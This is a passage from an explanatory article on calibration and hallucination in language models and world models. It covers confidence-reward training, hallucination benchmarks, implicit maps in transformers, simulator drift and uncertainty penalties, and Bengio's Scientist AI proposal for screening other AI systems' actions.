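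After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, so no threshold on it could have separated right answers from wrong ones. RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and its confidence was also much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

On the other sets, its calibration error was still 0.21. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 were overconfident by that much, about 69 per cent of them would be right. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, a user who trusted the stated confidence would lose an average of 0.24 points per answer. So even after this training, anyone setting a threshold for a new kind of question needs labelled examples of it.

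The training also asked the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating a confidence, but most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

In a version for maths problems, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of good uncertainty analysis. Its calibration improved further, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. They suggest that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its knowledge.

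Training for calibration also made the model's answers more coherent. When the model gave several different answers to a HotpotQA question, its confidence levels for them added up to about 1. On other kinds of questions, the total still tended to exceed 1, though by less than after ordinary training. Damani and colleagues warn that the model may still give high confidence to several answers that contradict each other.

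Later work builds on the same reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model states while reasoning, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) starts from RLCR and trains models to reason about distributions.

Training can also directly target the decision whether to answer. Yang and colleagues trained models to solve a problem or pass it on, and their results show that a model can abstain at the right rate but on the wrong questions. One fine-tuned model attempted 82.4 per cent of the maths problems and could solve 81.8 per cent of the full set. But only 79.0 per cent of its decisions were right, so it would have done slightly better by attempting every problem. The model trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8 per cent of the time.

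Having the model report its confidence is more flexible than having it decide whether to answer, because the user can change the threshold when the stakes change. But this works only if the confidence is calibrated, while a model trained to decide only has to decide correctly for the penalty used in training.

### How often models hallucinate in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, runs a benchmark of factual questions that penalises errors but not abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20 per cent, although only a sixth of its answers are wrong. The benchmark's main score is the percentage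 of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, which corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro highest at 13. A year later, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported a top score of 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon. The later score comes from a revised version of the benchmark, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

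The lowest hallucination rates have also fallen. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 with the lowest rate, at 17 per cent. In autumn, its list for the revised benchmark showed Gemini 4 Argon at 4 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 and Command A+ at 14.

These are the best results, not typical ones. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a post on the personal blog arrowtsx.dev, quoted much higher rates from the same benchmark in June: 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 48 for Claude Fable 5, 86 for GPT-5.5 and 94 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

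A low rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. In June, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. That rate means the model declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly. It would have had the same rate whether it knew most of the answers or hardly any.

We can roughly separate knowledge from abstention by combining the published figures. If Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11 per cent describe the same run, it answered about 59 per cent of the questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. About 7 per cent of its answers were therefore wrong. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent in April and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent, so it would have answered another 37 per cent of the questions wrongly, making about 39 per cent of its answers wrong. The versions of the benchmark differ,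 but the comparison suggests that the two models had similar knowledge and differed mainly in how often they guessed.

Abstaining is harder when an answer contains many claims. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The best configuration tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30 per cent of cases. Without web search, the same model hallucinated in about 60 per cent. The models tested date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

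On the research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's references that failed verification from 38.6 to 7 per cent. But even with search, in 29.5 per cent of cases the cited source didn't support what Claude wrote about it. A filter that withheld every answer containing such an error would also remove much correct text, while one that withheld only individual claims would first have to identify the unsupported ones.

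## Can a world model recognise and reject its own impossible predictions?

The term "world model" has two meanings. An implicit world model is the map of the world, if there is one, behind the outputs of a model trained only on sequences such as driving directions or chess moves. It fails when no single map could produce all the model's outputs, which resembles incoherence in stated probabilities. An explicit world model is a simulator trained to predict the next state or video frame, often so that a planner can test actions in it before taking them. It can produce a smooth, convincing video of something that could not happen, which is closer to hallucination.

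### Directions without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The models never saw the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly 100 per cent of the turns they predicted were legal, and a model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97 per cent of new trips.

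A model's ability to predict legal next turns is weak evidence that it has learned a correct map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time because columns are rarely full.

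They therefore looked at longer sequences. Their compression test takes two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. This is like asking a language model the same question in two phrasings. Their distinction test takes routes to different places and checks whether the model can tell which continuations are legal at only one of them.

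The next table shows how the results depended on the training routes. In the detour test, the researchers replaced some of the model's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it still completed a valid route.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
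| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The random-walk model was by far the best, with a nearly perfect distinction score. But the street map the researchers drew from its routes included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. They also drew a map from correct routes to which they had added random mistakes at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random mistakes alone don't explain the model's errors.

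Large language models did poorly on the same test when it was applied to puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But it scored only 0.21 on compression because, when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often allowed different statements to follow each set. These models are old, and the result may not hold for current ones.

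### A wrong map or a lost driver?

In a September 2026 reply, *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas dispute part of this conclusion. They examined the activations of the random-walk model and found a distinct pattern for each intersection. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from these patterns at least 90 per cent of the time. The patterns also affected the model's choices. When they replaced the current intersection's pattern with that of an intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the turn that would have been right from that intersection.

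Their evidence for the streets is a little weaker. They activated the pattern for an intersection, gave the model a turn as input, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. This was the correct next intersection for 76.6 per cent of streets.

If the map is this good, overlap between the model's intersection patterns can explain the illegal turns. Thousands of these patterns share a small part of the model's activation space. The signal for the true position weakens on long rides that are still far from the destination, which were rare in training. The pattern for another intersection can then dominate, and the model picks a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many mix-ups still produce a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

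This also changes how to interpret a failed compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both routes indicated the correct, shared intersection. The failures came later, when the continuation took the ride into unfamiliar territory.

To test the explanation, the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Success in a harsh detour test rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, so losing track of its position is not the model's only problem. The researchers had to supply the true position from the real map, so the model was not correcting itself.

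The reply's defence holds only for the random-walk model. In the two models trained on versions of shortest paths, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections with the same reliability, so the original conclusion still seems right for those models. The distinction matters to developers because a model that loses track of its position needs training on long routes, whereas one without a map needs different training data.

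Changing the training objective also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained a model to predict the next turn and also its own next internal state, given only its current state and that turn. This encourages it to keep a compact summary of where the taxi is. Its compression score was 0.71, compared with 0.65 for a model trained the ordinary way. With 75 per cent of turns replaced, 95 per cent of its routes were valid, compared with 85 per cent for the ordinary model. Both models went through the data six times instead of once, which may explain why even the ordinary one beat the 2024 result. Training a model to predict several turns ahead also raised the share of valid routes to 95 per cent, but didn't improve compression. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*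 (2026) reports that a modified version of this approach improves both compression and route validity.

A model that rarely makes illegal moves can still be easy to push into one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had an opponent play legal chess moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. One model, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 97.2 per cent of games against this opponent, compared with 17.2 per cent when the opponent played the moves the model rated most likely. None of the 24 models they tested always played legally. In most of them, the board position that researchers could read from the activations had no causal role in the choice of move, unlike the intersection patterns in the taxi model. Being able to read the state of the world from a model's activations therefore does not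 prove that the model uses it.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong law

A model can also predict what will happen without having learned why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions.

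Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search for a formula instead produced nonsense, and the results differed between five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, so it didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method did not cause the nonsense.

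Vafa and colleagues found a possible reason in the board game Othello. When they trained models to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real board. A model can predict the next move well without learning to distinguish boards that allow the same moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure on orbits to design choices. The 2025 model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated words. Liu and colleagues gave their model plain coordinates instead and limited how far back it could look. For short time steps, Newtonian motion follows

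$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where r is position, Δt is the time step and a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the third. A model that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

The model given two positions seems to have computed the force, while the model given a hundred seems to have fitted an ellipse. The researchers could read the force from the first model's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999), compared with about 0.9 for the second, from which they could read the shape of the ellipse instead. However, the more Newtonian model made worse long-range predictions than the one that fitted ellipses.

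This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, and measured what they could read from the activations. They did not test whether the model would apply the law to a new task.

### How simulators drift

An explicit simulator looks ahead by treating each prediction as if it were an observation and predicting the next step from it. Small errors therefore feed into later ones. If every step adds an error of ε and multiplies the existing error by a, the error after n steps is

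$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{a^n - 1}{a - 1}$$

With ε = 0.01 and a = 1.1, the error is 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty. When Liu and colleagues gave an early version of their orbit model fifty true positions and let it predict the next fifty, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding moderate noise to the positions during training made the predictions much more stable, because the model had learned to handle slightly wrong inputs, but too much noise obscured the orbit.

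A planner makes the problem worse because it compares many imagined futures and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose 100 plans are each worth 10 points, and the simulator's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 15, but that plan is still worth only 10. Real errors can be much larger. If a driving simulator lets a car pass through one particular wall, a planner looking for the fastest route will tend to send the car at that wall, even though it isn't searching for errors as the hostile chess opponent was.

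### Disagreement between simulators

The classic safeguard is to train several simulators from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to agree where training data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so a planner can use disagreement as a sign that a prediction is unreliable.

In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced MOPO, a method for learning from recorded data without further experiments. It subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

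$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda u$$

Here r is the predicted reward, u is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets how cautious the planner is. With λ = 1, a plan with a predicted reward of 15 and an uncertainty of 4 scores 11, and a plan with a predicted reward of 12 and an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 11.5, so the planner picks the second. MOPO measured u as the largest spread that any simulator in the group predicted for its own output, while other methods use the differences between the simulators' predictions.

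Yu and colleagues proved that if u bounds the simulator's error and λ is large enough, the penalised score never overstates how well a plan will do on average. In the same year, Rahul Kidambi and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, a simulator's equivalent of abstention, that ends the imagined run with a low reward as soon as the simulators' predictions differ too much.

Both guarantees depend on the uncertainty estimate, and simulators trained on the same data can all make the same error. For example, if a glass door is open in every recording of a robot in a kitchen, all the simulators will probably predict that the robot's arm can pass through the doorway, even when the door is closed. Comparing their predictions would not reveal this error, which is the counterpart of a self-consistent error in a language model.

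The other drawback is that five simulators take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes this as generally impractical for video models, which typically have billions of parameters.

### Warning signs inside one simulator

The clues from a single world model may be enough to detect its hallucinations. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games. It hallucinated in three ways. Sometimes it misperceived the scene, for example by redrawing an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one from its training data. Sometimes it failed to simulate the action it was given. Other predictions started correctly and then went wrong, as when the ball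 in Pong jumped back into play after a point.

They tested three warning signs, none of which needs labels or extra training:

- The program turns a predicted state into an image and back again, and measures how much the state has changed.
- The simulator refines each prediction in several passes, and the program measures how much the prediction moves between the later ones.
- The program repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures how much the results vary, much as semantic entropy does with repeated answers.

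All three scores rise when a lot is moving on screen, so the researchers divided them by the typical amount of motion. On 9,000 short sequences that the simulator had not seen, each score had a strong negative rank correlation, about −0.8, with the quality of the predicted video. However, the sequences came from the tasks used in training.

The first test can miss the error when the simulator replaces an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, because the familiar maze may survive the round trip. On average, though, the test did give higher scores to unfamiliar scenes. Its score was about 3.8 on ten new tasks and fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 after training on data from those tasks.

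### Correction by observation

Unlike a language model's answer to a historical question, a simulator's prediction can be checked by carrying out the action and seeing what happens. Hansen and Wang's program imagined several courses of action, used their first warning sign to pick the one with the most suspect prediction, carried it out, and added the result to the training data. The table compares this with other ways of collecting 50 runs per task on the ten new tasks. Video quality is the improvement in decibels over repeating the last frame, and the planning score runs from 0 to 1.

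| Source of new data | Video quality | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Doing nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Most suspect predictions | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Trained expert | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human players | +3.9 | 0.362 |

Collecting new data where predictions looked suspect worked nearly as well as using expert or human play, although each planning score rests on only three attempts per task. Data from random actions produced almost the same video quality as expert play but a much lower planning score, lower even than with no new data. So a simulator can become much more accurate on average without becoming more useful to a planner, which needs it to be accurate in the situations the planner chooses.

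Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models comes mainly from gaps in the training data. Their results support this for a fairly small simulator in artificial environments, but it remains an open question whether it holds for much larger models or for real robots with noisy sensors.

Some errors are easier to correct through observation than others. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a door is open, the robot will discover the mistake when it tries to go through, but if the simulator wrongly predicts that the door is locked, the planner will choose another route and never find out. Penalising uncertainty makes the second kind of error last longer because it keeps the robot away from unfamiliar situations. MOPO subtracts uncertainty from the reward, whereas Hansen and Wang's method steers towards it, so a developer has to decide when a robot should be cautious and when it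 should experiment. Some predictions, such as what happens if a car drives off a cliff, are too dangerous to test.

### Confidence in generated video

Mei and colleagues trained a video model to report its confidence in each small part of every frame. A probe on the model's internal features learns to estimate the probability that each part is within a chosen distance of the recorded video, so nobody has to label anything by hand. They train the probe with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. The model can then display its confidence as a heat map over the video.

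The researchers report that the method's confidence is well calibrated on two collections of robot-arm recordings, and that the method can detect unfamiliar conditions on a real robot. But confidence in each part of a frame doesn't determine confidence in the whole frame. If a frame has 100 parts, each with a 99 per cent chance of being accurate, the chance that they are all accurate could be anything from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on how often errors occur together.

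*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) proposes a method for estimating uncertainty that needs only a video model's outputs, so it can be used when the model's internals are private. The paper also provides a set of about 40,000 videos for testing such methods. It evaluates calibration by the rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy, which, like AUROC, measures ranking rather than calibration.

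*MEND* (2026) goes further and uses a confidence score to alter the prediction. It applies to simulators that predict a compressed description of the scene instead of an image, and computes the score from that description without labels. A program can then adjust the description to raise the score. As with repairs to incoherent probabilities, this does not necessarily make the prediction more accurate, so the benefit depends on how closely the score tracks accuracy on the task.

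### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what babies expect by showing them impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, applies a similar test to V-JEPA, a model that predicts learned features of a video instead of its pixels. The surprise score is the size of the difference between the predicted features and those of the frames that follow. In pairs of possible and impossible videos, the score was reliably higher for the impossible one. Even a version with 115 million parameters, and another trained on only a week of video, did significantly better than chance.

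Later tests found that surprise is not always a reliable sign of an impossible event. In a scene from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a ball goes behind a screen and should reappear almost 200 frames later. V-JEPA's surprise was no higher when the ball failed to reappear, even though the model's input still included frames showing the ball. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) reports that surprise rises and falls in nearly the same way in possible and impossible videos, so a little noise can determine which has the higher average.

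Comparing matched videos is also easier than filtering. Two videos of the same scene have the same lighting and motion, so any difference in the model's surprise probably comes from the impossible event. A filter scores one video at a time and needs a threshold that works for both a still room and a football match.

Surprise measures the gap between a prediction and an observation, so a simulator can't use it to detect an impossible prediction before there is an observation to compare it with. A second model has to judge the simulator's video instead. This may work if the two models learned from different data, but they could share the same mistaken expectations.

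### Building a law in or checking it afterwards

If we know a law the world obeys, we can design a simulator that can't break it. For example, the simulator can compute motion from a formula for energy in a way that keeps total energy constant, or keep objects on a list while they are out of sight. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 network by Pablo Lemos and colleagues that had Newton's laws of motion built in and did recover the law of gravity from orbits.

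Building in a physical law requires someone to know the law and when it applies. A pendulum simulator that always conserves energy will keep the pendulum swinging forever, whereas friction stops a real one. A fixed list of objects can't represent sugar dissolving in tea. Even the mild restriction to two past positions made Liu and colleagues' model less accurate over long periods.

Checking predictions afterwards lets the simulator learn from any data and lets a developer change the rules without retraining it. But the checker has to measure the relevant quantity, which is hard when the prediction is a video and the energy depends on masses that aren't visible. The checker also misses wrong predictions that satisfy the law, such as a planet on the wrong orbit with the right energy.

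When a prediction fails a check, moving it to the nearest one that obeys the law can make it worse, unlike moving probabilities to the nearest coherent set. Suppose a puck slides without friction at a speed of 1, so only its direction can change, and its true velocity is (1, 0). If the simulator predicts (−0.1, 0), the error is 1.1. The nearest velocity with the right speed is (−1, 0), which has an error of 2. The guarantee for probabilities relies on any mixture of two coherent sets being coherent, but the average of two velocities of speed 1 usually has a lower speed. Rejecting the prediction and asking for another avoids this problem, but it takes more computation and may leave a robot without a prediction when it has to act.

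### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system built around an explicit treatment of uncertainty. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions by weighing those theories. It would have no goals of its own. To reduce the risk that it develops goals, the researchers suggest training it on an objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world and asking it about hypothetical situations that its answers can't influence.

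One proposed use is to screen the actions of other AI systems. Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.9 gives an action a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.1 gives it a 50 per cent chance. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, or 5.9 per cent. A filter with a limit of 5 per cent would block the action, but a system that used only the more likely theory would allow it.

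If the inference machine did this calculation exactly, its credences would be coherent, because a weighted average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. But exact calculation is infeasible for a model of the whole world, so a neural network would have to approximate it. The hope is that the approximation improves with more computation. Until it is good enough, the network's answers could contradict one another, as any other model's can.

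Coherence would not make the answers true either. If all the theories that the world model generates share a false assumption, averaging them will preserve it, just as several simulators can all predict that a closed door is open. In a theoretical paper from 2024, Bengio and colleagues derived limits on the probability of harm by searching for the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible given the data. These limits hold only if the true theory is among those considered. The 2025 paper describes a design and a research plan, not a working system, so it has no measurements of how often the filter would block harmful or harmless actions.
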